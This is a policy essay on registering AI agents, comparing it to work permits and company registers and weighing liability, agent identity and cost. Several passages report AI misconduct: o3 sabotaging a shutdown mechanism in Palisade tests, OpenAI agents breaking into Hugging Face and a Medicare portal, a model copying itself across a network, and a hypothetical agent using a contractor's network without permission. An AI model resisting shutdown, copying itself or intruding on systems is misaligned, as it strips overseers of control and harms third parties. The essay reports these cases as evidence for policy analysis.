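At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, the historian Yuval Noah Harari described AI systems as immigrants who need no visa and travel at the speed of light. Opponents of immigration often worry that newcomers will take jobs, change the culture and be loyal to another country, and Harari argued that these worries apply to AI. He was warning about what countries may be letting in, and did not set out a permit system.

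The comparison with immigration is useful because it treats entry as something a country can decide. But an immigrant crosses a border and then lives in one place, whereas an agent on a single server can trade in many countries on the same day. Immigrants also have interests and rights. A worker may lose their income if E-Verify wrongly refuses them, while an agent's owner loses some business if a register wrongly refuses the agent, so a country could reasonably accept more mistaken refusals of agents than of people.

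Harari's point about jobs leads to a different policy from Hadfield's. Hadfield wants agents to register so that someone can sue over what they do, which doesn't require limiting their number. To protect human workers, a government would have to refuse permits. The American studies give little reason to expect this to help, since neither Bohn and Lofstrom nor Ayromloo and colleagues found that native-born workers gained when states made it harder to hire unauthorised ones. But this is weak evidence about AI, because the result depends on how easily one kind of worker can replace another, and an agent may replace an office worker more or less easily than an undocumented builder replaces a native-born one.

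The record on penalties matters more for Hadfield's proposal. In the United States, enforcement has fallen mainly on workers, who can lose their jobs, their liberty and their right to stay. A government cannot jail software, so penalties would have to fall on the companies that operate agents and those that deal with them. American authorities have seldom prosecuted businesses for hiring unauthorised workers, and a counterparty check for agents would depend on penalising businesses more often.

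### When would an operator register?

A simple calculation shows why so much depends on counterparties. The figures that follow are an illustration, not estimates of a real market.

Suppose an operator's agent would earn G in a year if everyone were willing to deal with it. Registration costs c. A share v of the market, measured by revenue, refuses unregistered agents, and an unregistered operator has a probability q of paying a fine F. A registered operator earns G − c. An unregistered one can expect (1 − v)G − qF. Registering therefore pays when

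c < vG + qF.

If G is $100,000, q is 2% and F is $50,000, the expected fine is $1,000. If counterparties with 60% of the market refuse unregistered agents, registration pays as long as it costs less than $61,000. If only 5% refuse, the limit falls to $6,000. To create the $61,000 incentive through fines alone, with the same 2% chance of catching an offender, a government would have to set the fine at $3.05 million.

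E-Verify gives a rough idea of what v might be under a weakly enforced rule. Only 14% of employers use it, and v = 0.14 would put the limit at $15,000. But large employers are more likely to check, and Ayromloo and colleagues found about 32 E-Verify queries for every 100 private-sector hires in 2015. At v = 0.32, the limit is $33,000.

Honest operators would probably register at any of these levels. If registering an agent cost about as much as forming a company, under $300, even the $6,000 limit would be more than enough. Registration would cost a fraudster more because it makes it easier for victims to sue. Someone who expects $200,000 in claims after registering would not join even if every counterparty checked, since the limit at v = 1 is $101,000. Checks can still shrink this operator's market, reducing their expected earnings to $39,000 at v = 0.6.

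The formula assumes that counterparties always recognise unregistered agents. If they caught only 46%, Westat's central estimate of the share of unauthorised workers that E-Verify caught, the limit at v = 0.6 would drop from $61,000 to $28,600. The formula also treats every refused sale as lost, although the operator may find another customer who does not check. It leaves out mistaken refusals of registered agents, which lower the value of registration, and any extra trust that registered agents earn, which raises it.

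Its largest omission is that v depends on counterparties' decisions. A shop that checks agents must pay for the software and may turn away a profitable customer, so it will check only if it fears a penalty or a loss from dealing with a bad agent. Some shops may find it simpler to refuse every agent. Bohn and Lofstrom describe a similar risk in hiring, where employers who want to avoid trouble may pass over applicants who look or sound foreign, including those with permission to work.

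### Agents that stay outside the register

A country can use access to its customers to make foreign operators register. If American businesses may deal only with registered agents, an operator in another country has to register to sell to them, so Hadfield describes registration as in practice a condition of market access. The 2024 essay adds that states could require a local person or company that claimants can sue to be named for any agent that does business there, as they usually do for businesses from elsewhere. Arbel and colleagues suggest that countries could also recognise each other's registers if these met minimum standards. This system would be only as reliable as its weakest register, especially if operators could register through shell companies.

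Work authorisation would be harder to enforce for downloadable models, because a person can run one on their own computer, where no AI company can see what the agent does or cut it off. Developers could train models to identify themselves before making a deal, but Arbel and colleagues point out that users may remove this behaviour. They cite a downloadable OpenAI model that other people modified to remove most of its safeguards.

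Arbel and colleagues rely more on the agent's need for resources. They describe an agent outside the system as "unbanked", because legitimate financial firms would refuse it and anyone who sold it computing power could not enforce the contract. This would make a large operation difficult, but it would do less to stop a small one whose owner already has a computer and accepts cryptocurrency.

Trade would also move towards people who do not check, as work in the American states moved towards small firms. The shift might be smaller for agents, because a payment company could check them on behalf of every shop that uses it, whereas a small employer has to learn E-Verify and run each check itself. Card networks already screen merchants, so much of the necessary system exists. Lawmakers could also avoid the problem with the word "knowingly" by penalising a business for failing to check, which is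 easier to prove than what it knew about the agent.

None of this covers harm outside a transaction, because a counterparty check only controls access to trade. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal was not buying or selling anything, so Services Australia had no occasion to ask for its registration.

### What permission to work does not show

An I-9 does not show whether a new worker can drive a forklift or has stolen from a previous employer. Employers find that out through interviews, references and trial periods.

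A counterparty would learn equally little about an agent's skill or honesty from its registration. A registered agent might give bad tax advice or lie about the goods it sells. Customers might mistake a government registration number for a mark of approval, much as people can mistake an entry in a trade register for proof of training.

Hadfield expects governments to add requirements later, such as rules on how developers must train agents, and to withdraw the registration of agents that break the law. But once an authority can reject an agent because of how it was trained, the scheme has become a form of licensing. It then needs a test that separates good agents from bad ones, which work authorisation does not provide.

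## What counts as one AI agent?

A register of AI agents needs a rule about what gets its own entry. Registers of people can give each body one entry, and a company becomes a separate legal person only when it registers. An agent is software, so its operator can copy it, divide its work among the copies, merge the results, replace its underlying model, or pause and restart it. Hadfield listed this problem in 2024 among the "thorny questions" that a registration scheme would have to answer.

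An entry could cover any of these:

- the model's weights, which are the numbers that a developer fixes in training and that determine how the model responds;
- a configuration, meaning a model together with its instructions, tools and stored memory;
- a deployment, meaning everything one business runs for one purpose, such as a shop's sales assistant;
- a session, meaning one conversation or task with its own history;
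- a running process, meaning a single program at work, such as a sub-agent that a session has started;
- the legal entity, usually a company, that operates the agents.

The weights are the easiest to identify. Software can compute a hash from them, which is a short digital fingerprint that is the same for every exact copy. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that the hash can therefore group agents that use the same release but cannot distinguish one from another.

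A configuration is more specific but less stable. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) notes that an operator can change an agent's instructions and tools, and that an attacker can insert instructions. It cites figures that only 21.9% of organisations give agents separate identities, while 45.6% run them on shared access keys. Where agents share a key, even the company running them may be unable to tell from its logs which one acted.

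A computer would be a poor unit for counting AI agents. Successive steps of one conversation may run in New York, Texas and California, and a single chip can work on many conversations at once (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026, *Where is the Mind?*).

### One model, 1,000 sessions, 6,000 processes

Suppose a furniture company licenses a model from a developer and uses it to sell tables online. It has 1,000 sessions open, each with a different shopper. Each session has started five sub-agents for tasks such as checking stock and arranging delivery, which makes 6,000 processes in all. The main agents share one set of instructions and the sub-agents share another. Registration costs $300 per entry. One session has cheated a shopper by taking a deposit for a table that does not exist.

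| Unit | Entries | Fee | What revocation stops | What the next shopper can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | $300 | Every agent that uses the model, including other companies' agents | The model's record across all its users |
| Configuration | 2 | $600 | Agents with those instructions, until the company edits them | The record since the last edit |
| Deployment | 1 | $300 | The company's sales assistant | The sales assistant's record |
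| Session | 1,000 | $300,000 | One conversation | Almost nothing, because the session is new |
| Running process | 6,000 | $1.8 million | One program, which the session can replace | Almost nothing |
| Legal entity | 1 | $300 | Every agent the company runs | The company's whole record |

A session may last ten minutes, so if the fee were charged per session, the company would owe another $300,000 for the next thousand shoppers. It could cut the bill by serving many people in one session, but that would risk mixing up their private details. France's window tax similarly led people to build houses with fewer windows.

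Revoking the model's registration because a furniture shop's agent lied could also stop a hospital's agent that runs on the same model. Revoking the session's registration would end one conversation, but the company could open an identical session within seconds.

A shopper can find out whether an agent has cheated before only if "the agent" means something that existed before the current session. Suppose the model cheated in 20 of the furniture company's last 1,000 sessions. The shopper's session opened a minute ago, so it has no record of cheating. Suppose the same model also ran 99,000 sessions for other businesses and cheated in 30 of them. Its overall rate is then 50 in 100,000, or 0.05%, far below the 2% rate at the furniture company. Only the deployment's record, or the company's, would show the shopper the 2% rate.

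The deployment therefore looks like the most useful unit for shoppers and regulators. But the company decides where one deployment ends and another begins, and it could run the same assistant under ten names so that each collects only two complaints.

### Boundaries that law can draw

Hadfield regards this as a familiar task for the law, which is good at making "artificial boundaries around things so we can deal with them". A new business must choose a name that nobody else has registered, and a partnership must formally dissolve before it can "disappear". Similar rules would deal with the ten names. A statute could treat everything a company uses to sell to the public as one deployment, and keep its entry open, even during a pause, until the operator files to close it.

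A register can also record several units at once. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares its scheme to aircraft records, which identify a particular Boeing 747 and can hold information about all 747s. The proposed identifier has one part for the system, meaning the model and the software that runs it, and another for the instance, which is roughly a chat session. The furniture company's 1,000 sessions would share the first part and differ in the second. Each ID would also link to a description of the system and a database of incidents.

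They suggest rules for the awkward cases:

- A session that a user saves and later reloads keeps its ID.
- If a user asks for a second answer and continues from both, each branch gets a new ID with a link to their common ancestor.
- If two sessions merge, the result gets a new ID with links to both, because the originals can keep running.
- A system that someone has fine-tuned, meaning trained further for a particular use, gets a new system ID with a link to the old one.

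In one scenario, a user tells an agent to run a telephone scam, and the agent starts sub-agents to make the calls, perhaps through several AI companies. The telephone company records each sub-agent's ID, so the police can follow the links from those IDs back to the first agent and its user.

A user can break these links by manually copying an old conversation into a new one. The scheme also relies on the company running the agent to issue the ID, and Chan and colleagues leave open how it would work for people who run models themselves. They recommend limited experiments in which services would still admit agents without IDs but could restrict how much those agents can do.

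*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares agent IDs to the process numbers that let an operating system monitor one program and limit its resources. It also warns that attackers could use the IDs to single out particular agents and their users. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* judged it too early to say whether such schemes would work at scale.

If they do work, a register does not have to choose a single way of counting agents. The furniture company could pay for one entry, a regulator could suspend the sales assistant, and an investigator could still find the session that took the deposit.

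### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues think such boundaries solve only half the problem. Thin identity, in their terms, links an agent's action to the person or company behind it. Thick identity sorts agents into lasting units with coherent goals of their own, so that a penalty reaches the unit that misbehaved.

One paper begins with a story set in 2030. Someone lets Claude, Anthropic's model, improve a slow home internet connection. Claude starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service that uses GPT-7, and sends out small Qwen models to examine nearby routers. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of the agents used a defence contractor's network without permission. The Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody recognises the version of Claude that approved the connection. Thin identity would show whose agent used the network, while thick identity would show whether the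 18 Claudes were one agent or 18, and whether the Qwens belonged with them.

Arbel and colleagues argue that making owners pay for the harm their agents cause will not be enough. An owner may be abroad, dead or unable to pay, and often could not have prevented the harm. They compare the agent to a Walmart employee who goes on a murderous rampage. Walmart should pay if a manager ordered the violence or if the company could easily have prevented it. Usually, though, only the employee knows the plan, and can prevent the harm simply by not carrying it out. An AI agent likewise makes many decisions that its owner never sees, and checking them all could cost more than the agent saves.

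Agents can also respond to penalties imposed on them directly. An agent that pursues a goal will change its plan when that plan becomes a worse way to reach the goal. If it would lose money or computing power that it needs for the goal by breaking the law, a competent agent will obey the law, whether or not it feels anything. This works only if the penalty falls on the agent that has the goal.

Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, Anna and Betty. In one version, Anna gets the blame for whatever either twin does, and Betty does not care what happens to Anna, so punishing Anna will never deter Betty. In the other version, both twins are happy as long as either one gets what she wants. Anna will confess to Betty's crimes, or give Betty her own money before a court can take it, and the law has to punish both to deter either. For the purpose of deterrence, there are two agents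 in the first version and one in the second.

*Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (CLS Blue Sky Blog), by the same authors, applies this to real models: "punishing Claude to deter Qwen would do no good". If a regulator suspends Claude after Qwen has cheated, Qwen loses nothing and may gain Claude's customers. Two sessions of the same model can also have different goals. One may have instructions to book a user's flight to Istanbul and the other to book it to Copenhagen.

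Arbel and colleagues give six reasons why finding the right units is hard. Agents work in swarms, cooperate with other companies' models, have their parts replaced over time, appear and vanish within seconds, and can copy themselves, and nobody can reliably read their goals from their weights. They propose that the law create a unit, a company run by AI agents, and that the agents risk losing the company's property if they misbehave. As in Hadfield's answer, the law draws the boundary, but Arbel and colleagues expect the agents inside it to organise themselves around shared goals.

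### Do agents respond to penalties and keep their goals?

Arbel and colleagues built an online simulation to show that agents respond to incentives. Readers can change the legal consequences that a language model faces and watch how its choices change. The simulation is evidence that a model can react to a penalty it knows about, but it does not show that agents doing real work would learn of a penalty or give it more weight than the habits they acquired in training.

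They also cite tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers added a warning that the computer held the model's only copy and that it would never run again, the models that already resisted did so more. The stakes therefore affected behaviour, but o3 also resisted less when the researchers changed "allow yourself to be shut down" to "allow the machine to be shut down". A penalty would be an unreliable deterrent if its effect depended on wording like this.

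The evidence for stable goals is weaker. Beckmann and Butlin report that the philosopher David Chalmers rejects the model as the relevant individual, partly because one model behaves differently across contexts. Simon Goldstein, a co-author of *How to Count AIs*, has himself argued, in work with Harvey Lederman, that attributing beliefs and desires to a whole model is a poor way to predict its behaviour.

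Beckmann and Butlin find more continuity within a single conversation, where the model draws on its stored processing of earlier words each time it produces a new one. Some traits also extend across conversations. For example, fine-tuning a model on the narrow task of writing insecure code can produce a malicious character that appears in unrelated conversations. Beckmann and Butlin therefore take seriously the idea that a recurring character, or persona, could be the right unit.

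These findings suggest that neither a session nor a whole model is an ideal target for deterrence. A session is more likely to have coherent goals, but it may end before anyone complains, let alone before a court rules. The model lasts much longer, but its behaviour is less consistent. An agent that ran for months with its own memory and budget would be a better target than either, and Arbel and colleagues expect agents to run for longer in future.

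### What if the responsible person simply pays?

The opposing view is that thin identity is enough, because an owner who pays for the harm has good reason to prevent it, and no court needs to decide how many agents were involved. Suppose each of the furniture company's 20 cheated shoppers lost a $400 deposit. If they all claim, the company owes $8,000 for every 1,000 sessions. A monitoring program that stopped the cheating for $5,000 would save it $3,000. If monitoring cost $20,000, the company would pay the claims instead, but the shoppers would still get their money back and the company would still have a reason to look for a better model.

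This depends on people making claims. If only five shoppers do, the company owes $2,000, so the $5,000 program no longer pays for itself. A public record of complaints would help by adding lost sales to the cost of cheating.

The comparison with Walmart also understates an owner's control over software. A company can test a model on thousands of simulated shoppers before using it, read its messages, cap its spending and replace it overnight. An employer cannot test a new employee that thoroughly. Employees also have wages and liberty to lose, whereas an agent has nothing of its own unless the law allows it to control property.

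Control over agents has limits. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, even though OpenAI was better placed than almost anyone to supervise them. But OpenAI could be sued and could change how it tests agents, so the incident supports stricter duties on developers more than it supports penalties on the agents.

Thin identity is weakest when the owner cannot pay or is out of reach. In those cases, a penalty on the agent would compensate victims only if the agent controlled property that a court could seize. Compulsory insurance could provide the same money without anyone having to work out the agent's goals. For ordinary commerce, thin identity and a record for each deployment seem sufficient for now. The case for thick identity would be stronger if agents managed large sums for long periods with little supervision.

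### When the model underneath changes

Suppose the furniture company switches to another developer's model but keeps its instructions, customer records and shop name. Chan and colleagues would change the system part of the ID, because they treat ChatGPT running on GPT-4 and ChatGPT running on GPT-3.5 as different systems.

Zhao and Zhao (2026) argue in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* that an agent can migrate to a new model rather than "die" when its old one is replaced. They define a lasting agent by its identity record, its memory and its "body" of code, instructions and tools, and treat the model as a replaceable part. When they moved one working agent from OpenAI's Codex to Claude, it kept its identity, memory, code version and the numbers of its past tasks. They add that this does not show the agent behaves the same way on the new model.

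If someone copies an agent's files to two servers, both copies have the same ID, so the ID alone isn't enough to determine which one may act. Zhao and Zhao's procedure requires the old copy to stop work before the new one takes over, but a malicious copy with working passwords could ignore this requirement.

*Identity Is More Than Recall* (2026) presents a benchmark for whether an agent's behaviour stays consistent with its given mission and values when different models run it. But each run starts afresh, so the benchmark does not test one agent before and after an actual change of model.

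Philosophers disagree about whether switching models in the middle of a conversation creates a new individual. Beckmann and Butlin think it does, while Chalmers counts the whole thread as one individual. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) describes a third approach, under which an AI system remains the same artefact if people can trust it to the same degree in the same contexts, whatever its physical make-up.

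A register can use parts of each answer. The agent's number, responsible person and complaints should stay on its record when the model changes. Otherwise, the furniture company could erase its 20 complaints by switching models. Similarly, a company that replaces its entire staff keeps its name and debts. But any permission that depended on a test of the old model should lapse until the new one passes. The register could also record the date of the change, so that a shopper might see 20 complaints in the 1,000 sessions before it and two in the 1,000 after.

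The operator may not know that the model has changed. Chan and colleagues found that by April 2024 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the original system card, its published description of the model. A duty to report changes would therefore have to cover developers as well as operators. Some services also switch between models within a conversation, which could mean several filings an hour. A more practical rule would have the operator register a list of models and file again only when the list changes.

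Regulators would also need to record why they revoked a registration. If they suspended the furniture agent because its model invented stock, a better model might justify letting it return. If the company had instructed the agent to take deposits for tables it did not have, a new model could follow the same instructions.

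## Can a register tie an agent to someone who can be sued?

A company register gives anyone with a claim against a company its exact legal name, its address and a registered agent to receive legal papers. Lawyers call the formal delivery of those papers service of process, and a court will not normally decide a claim against a defendant who has not received them.

### A claim against a company in another state

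Suppose a restaurant in Ohio pays a Texas furniture company $40,000 for tables that never arrive. To get its money back, the restaurant takes these steps:

1. It finds the company's legal name. The website may show only a brand, so the restaurant takes the name from the invoice and checks it in the Texas register, which does not accept a new company whose name is too close to an existing one.
2. It chooses a court with personal jurisdiction, meaning power over this particular defendant. An Ohio court probably has it, because the company agreed to deliver goods to Ohio and the dispute is about that delivery.
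3. It serves the papers on the registered agent. A company that does enough business in Ohio must register there too and name an agent in the state. If this one only ships orders to Ohio, the restaurant can serve its agent in Texas. If the company no longer has an agent, Texas law lets the restaurant serve the secretary of state instead.
4. If the company ignores the papers, the restaurant asks for a default judgment, which lets it win without a trial.
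5. It collects the money. A Texas court will normally enforce the Ohio judgment against the company's bank account, if there is anything in it.

Registration helps most with the third step. Papers delivered to the registered agent count as delivered to the company, so its directors cannot avoid service by moving office or leaving their post unopened. To encourage registration, states usually bar an out-of-state company that should have registered from suing in their courts until it does.

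### The same claim against an AI agent

Suppose an AI agent sold the tables through a website that names nobody, and took payment in cryptocurrency. The restaurant cannot complete the first step. American courts often let a claimant sue an unnamed "John Doe" while looking for the real defendant, but a federal court normally allows only 90 days to serve the papers. Nobody would have to pay a default judgment against John Doe.

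If a register linked the agent to a responsible person, the restaurant could look up the agent's number and serve the person named there, but it might still have to prove that this person is liable for the sale. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that a register's effect depends on the law behind it. Outsiders may rely on a company register for the directors' names. Under the Torrens system of land registration, registering a sale makes the buyer the owner. A register of agents could merely supply a name, or a statute could make the registered person a party to every contract the agent signs. Under such a statute, the restaurant would not have to argue about what the agent had permission to do.

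Legislators would also have to correct a bad incentive in agency law that the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2026) has identified. A principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal exercises, so an operator might avoid liability by leaving its AI agent uncontrolled. Kolt would divide liability among the people who design, deploy and use an agent, according to who could best have prevented the harm and who can pay for it. A register would then need to name the developer as well as the operator.

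Blycha and colleagues are more confident than Hadfield that courts will hold operators liable. They argue that so many incidents have become public that operators should now expect agents to exceed their instructions. Courts generally ask whether someone could have foreseen the kind of harm, not exactly how it would happen. If judges accept this argument, operators will find it harder to claim that the harm was unforeseeable, and the remaining difficulty will be finding the operators.

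That difficulty does not arise with the best-known companies. California already knew whom to sue when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over several alleged cyberattacks, including the Hugging Face breach. Its case depends on whether OpenAI had adequate safeguards and whether it misled the public about safety, and a register would not settle either question.

### Werbach's three tiers

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes a register that operators would join for the benefits. It has three tiers:

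- Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier, which makes it visible to the legal system.
- Standard registration adds the agent's function, the deployer responsible for it, the data it may use and how autonomous it is. In return, the deployer receives legal protections, including limited liability.
- Full registration also requires a surety bond, which is a guarantee that money will be available to pay claims, and an agreed procedure for disputes. A smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, would hold the bond. The procedure would be in a Ricardian contract, which both people and software can read.

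Courts could remove the protection from deployers who abused it, just as they sometimes make a company's owners pay its debts. Werbach also expects the records to help insurers price cover for agents. Cheaper insurance would attract more operators to the register, so governments would not have to make registration compulsory.

The basic tier would not help the restaurant much, because the restaurant could not serve legal papers on an identifier. The standard tier gives it a defendant, but the reward for registering comes partly at the expense of people with claims.

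Suppose an agent causes $200,000 of harm, and registration limits the deployer's liability to $50,000. A well-known retailer would have to pay the full $200,000 if it were unregistered, because its customers can easily find it. Registering saves it $150,000, which its customers lose. An anonymous operator with a one in ten chance of being found can expect to pay $20,000 if it stays unregistered and $50,000 if it registers, so it doesn't register. Limited liability on its own would therefore appeal most to the operators who are already easiest to sue.

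Operators can already get limited liability by forming an ordinary company, so Werbach's register would have to offer them something more. The bond is more useful to claimants because it provides money even when the deployer has none.

### A register that records what an agent may do

The Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), which Blycha and colleagues published in November 2026, would control agents before they act. Werbach's scheme mostly deals with misconduct afterwards, through liability, bonds and dispute procedures.

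Under AULA, a furniture company would register its sales agent when it created the agent. The company would attach a "Genesis Contract", comparable to a birth certificate, which records who made the agent and who owns and controls it. It would also attach an "Agent Workforce Mandate", which sets out what the agent may do, when it must ask a person and when the company must suspend it. Both documents combine ordinary legal language with clauses that software can apply.

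A program called a legal interlock would compare each proposed act with the documents, then allow it, deny it, or refer it to a person or another system for a decision. If the mandate limited timber orders to $10,000, the interlock would stop a $12,000 order before it reached the supplier. When two companies' agents traded, both would apply the same version of the contract and sign a record of the result, so the companies would have matching evidence in a later dispute.

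Each sub-agent would have its own entry, linked to the agent that created it, and could never have wider authority than that agent. The company could not avoid responsibility by blaming a sub-agent that no longer exists.

Software can enforce a spending limit more easily than good judgement. Blycha and colleagues give the example of a contract that tells an agent to act "as a good agent". A programmable clause in that contract might require the agent to call home five times a day for instructions on how many cinema tickets to buy. The agent could make every call and still behave badly. A second program, or later a court, could therefore assess its conduct against the broader standard.

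An operator that registered would gain access to businesses that refuse unregistered agents. It would also have records to show a court or an insurer. Blycha and colleagues add that companies could more easily value and license registered agents as assets.

AULA's register is awkward for claimants, however, because its public part is "name-blind". People can search for an agent but can't see the name of the person behind it, which an ordinary company register would show to anyone. Hiding the name protects privacy and business secrets, and a customer would normally know the company's name from their contract. But a rival harmed by an agent's false safety warnings has no contract with the company and would presumably have to ask the registrar or a court for the name.

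AULA is also untested. Blycha and colleagues leave testing its effect on harm to future simulations, and they invite governments and businesses to discuss in commercial confidence how to build it. Nooriam, the company that developed AULA's open protocols, currently oversees them. A government that adopted AULA would depend on Nooriam for specifications and certification unless an independent standards body took over, which Blycha and colleagues suggest could happen.

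They also describe a simpler proposal from Avishka Wickramaratna, published by Ledger, a cryptocurrency security company. A registered agent would carry limits like those Arbel and colleagues propose, and its owner would authorise them with a hardware signing device, which Ledger sells.

None of these registers would include an agent that copies itself without anyone's permission, because the copies have no responsible person to register them. In October 2026 Anthropic researchers reported that an openly available model had spread to every machine in an eight-machine network in four of five trials. The researchers had made the machines trivially easy to break into, so the result is weak evidence about well-defended networks. Blycha and colleagues accept that AULA could only get registered businesses to refuse such copies.

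### What existing AI registers record

Several governments already keep or plan registers for AI, but most record services, products or companies.

| Register | What gets an entry | What the entry records |
|---|---|---|
| China's algorithm filings | An algorithm in an online service that could influence public opinion | The provider, the type of algorithm, its use and the provider's own assessment |
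| China's chatbot filings | A generative AI service open to the public | The service, its provider and a filing number |
| EU database of high-risk systems | An AI system intended for a listed use, such as recruitment | The provider, the system's purpose and whether it is on the market |
| New York's register of frontier developers | A large developer of the most advanced models | The company and its owners |
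| China's agent identity codes | One AI agent | An account, an identity code and credentials |

The first four leave out individual agents because their designers had other aims. China wanted to supervise services that reach large audiences, so one entry can cover a chatbot that holds millions of conversations. Some Chinese entry rules also include a test, which makes the system closer to licensing than to registration. Hadfield describes a 2024 draft standard under which a model would have to answer a set percentage of questions "correctly".

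The European Union based its AI Act largely on product safety law, which deals with types of product. A provider must register a high-risk system before selling it or putting it into service. The same applies to a system that is on the Act's list of sensitive uses but that the provider has judged not to be high-risk. Most agents that shop or sell probably fall outside the list. Even when an agent is registered, as Blycha and colleagues point out, registration does not connect its actions to its record.

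New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect in January 2027, covers only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which are already easy to find. In 2023 Hadfield, Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly proposed a different national register. Developers would tell the government how large their most advanced models are, what data they used and what tests they ran. The register would help officials understand the technology, but its contents would be confidential, so a claimant could not search it.

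China has since moved towards registering individual agents. In June 2026 it published seven standards for connecting them, which *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard* (Cao, 2026) described as the country's first national standard for agent connectivity. According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026), a registration service verifies an agent, opens an account for it and issues it a unique code. The service can later suspend, reactivate or revoke the registration.

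The standards are only guidance for now. SESEC's bulletin *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* reports that Chinese officials plan to make the identity codes mandatory after pilot projects. The government also plans a national registration platform and will require filings for agents in high-risk sectors such as healthcare, according to City News Service's *China Unveils First Comprehensive AI Agent Regulations*. The newsletter Geopolitechs compares the policy to planning a future internet on which agents deal with each other directly. A code would help agents recognise one another there, but to help a claimant, the law would also have to specify who is liable for the agent and let the claimant find out their name.

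In November 2026, Tin Pei Ling, a member of Singapore's parliament, proposed a register that would show an agent's identity and what it has authority to do. The government supported the aim but wants to build on industry standards before deciding whether it needs a national register (AsiaOne, *Who answers for AI agents?*, 2026). Its technology agency is building an internal register of the agents that public bodies use and the officers responsible for them. The internal register comes closer than the Chinese codes to tying each agent to a person, though the officers answer to their agencies and would not necessarily be the right people to sue.

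In the United States, the AI AGENT Act would have the government's standards institute find or develop ways to check an agent's registration status, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

### Do company registers identify real people?

A register of agents could name a company as the responsible person, so it would share any weakness in the company register. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman looked for such a weakness by testing whether firms that set up companies for clients verify who those clients are, as international standards say they should. Posing as consultants who wanted to form companies discreetly, they sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 of these firms in 182 countries.

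Of the firms that replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents at all. Firms in tax havens followed the standards more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. The researchers also varied the emails. Mentioning the rules made firms no more likely to ask for identification, even when the email also mentioned penalties. Firms asked less often when the supposed client offered extra money to avoid the rules.

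Suppose the sales agent's entry names a shell company, which has no real business and can hide its owner. The restaurant can sue the shell, serve its registered agent and win by default, but then find an empty bank account and no trace of the owner. Arbel and colleagues, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describe a corporation as "a registered name with identifiable assets", but this shell has only the name.

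Britain has responded by checking identities. Companies House, the company register, used to accept most filings without verifying them. In 2013 a businessman named Kevin Brewer registered a company in the name of Vince Cable, then the business minister, to show how easy it was. The authorities later prosecuted him for filing false information. Since 18 November 2025 new directors have had to prove their identity, as have people who control a company, for example by owning more than a quarter of its shares. Existing directors had up to a year to comply.

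Identity checks should stop people from registering companies under invented names. They will work less well against nominees, who let someone else use their name, usually for a fee. A nominee can pass honestly, because the check establishes who they are and not whether they really run the company. E-Verify has a similar problem with borrowed identities.

The United States has gone the other way. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned or controlled them, and the Treasury expected about 32.6 million to report in 2024, the first year. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States. The duty now applies only to foreign companies that register to do business in an American state, and they need not report American owners. The restaurant could not have searched these records in any case, because Congress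 reserved them mainly for law enforcement, regulators and banks. State filings often name a company's managers but not its owners, and some states ask for neither.

An American register of agents could close part of this gap by requiring a verified human for every entry. That would help investigators more than claimants, since a real person may have no money either. A bond or compulsory insurance would help the restaurant more, because it could pay out even if no one discovered who owned the shell.

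### What would registration cost small operators?

Each extra safeguard makes registration more expensive. *The Regulation of Entry* (2002), by Simeon Djankov and three co-authors, measured what entry rules cost new businesses in 85 countries. Starting a simple firm took two official procedures in Canada and 21 in the Dominican Republic. The official cost averaged 47% of a country's annual income per person. Countries with heavier entry rules had more corruption and larger unofficial economies, but their goods and services were no better. The comparison cannot prove that the rules caused the corruption, since a corrupt government may also write more rules.

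In a later study, *License to Sell* (2011), Miriam Bruhn found that faster business registration in Mexico raised the number of registered businesses by 5% in the industries it covered. The new owners were mostly former employees. People who already ran unregistered businesses were no more likely to register, and the incomes of existing registered owners fell by about 3% as competition increased. This supports Friedman's suspicion that established firms can benefit from barriers to entry.

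Easier entry also admits weaker firms. *Do Entry Regulations Deter Entrepreneurship and Job Creation?* (Lee Branstetter and colleagues, 2014) examines a Portuguese reform that let people form a company in about an hour. The additional firms were mostly small, had less educated owners and were less likely to survive their first two years. A fee for registering agents might likewise discourage both careless operators and honest beginners.

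An experiment in Sri Lanka suggests that low fees would not be enough to get small operators to register. Suresh de Mel, David McKenzie and Christopher Woodruff (2013) offered to explain registration to unregistered businesses and refund its cost, but this had no effect. About a fifth of owners registered when offered between half a month's and one month's profit, and about half did when offered two months' profit. The most common obstacle was proving a right to the land the business used, so a document requirement can keep honest people out even when registration is free.

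This evidence supports Werbach's view that operators need a reward, and Hadfield's view that they need customers who insist on registration. It also suggests that the paperwork for an agent should require little beyond a verified name and an address for legal papers, but AULA requires much more. A large retailer can pay lawyers and engineers to write a mandate that software can apply, but a person who uses one agent to sell second-hand books would need a cheap template from a platform.

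A $300 fee would take 60% of the bookseller's income if the agent earned $500 a year, but would hardly matter to a business that earned $1 million. A bond would widen the difference, because bond companies usually charge more to customers with weak credit. If an established firm were charged 2% a year and a newcomer 10%, a $50,000 bond would cost the firm $1,000 a year and the newcomer $5,000.

Lawmakers could make registration free and require no bond for operators with less than $20,000 in annual sales, the INFORM Act's threshold for naming sellers to buyers. An operator might then divide a large business among dozens of small agents to stay under that limit. To prevent this, the limit would have to apply to the combined sales of all the agents registered to one responsible person, and the registrar would need to detect when several shell companies had the same owner.

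## Could an AI agent run a company of its own?

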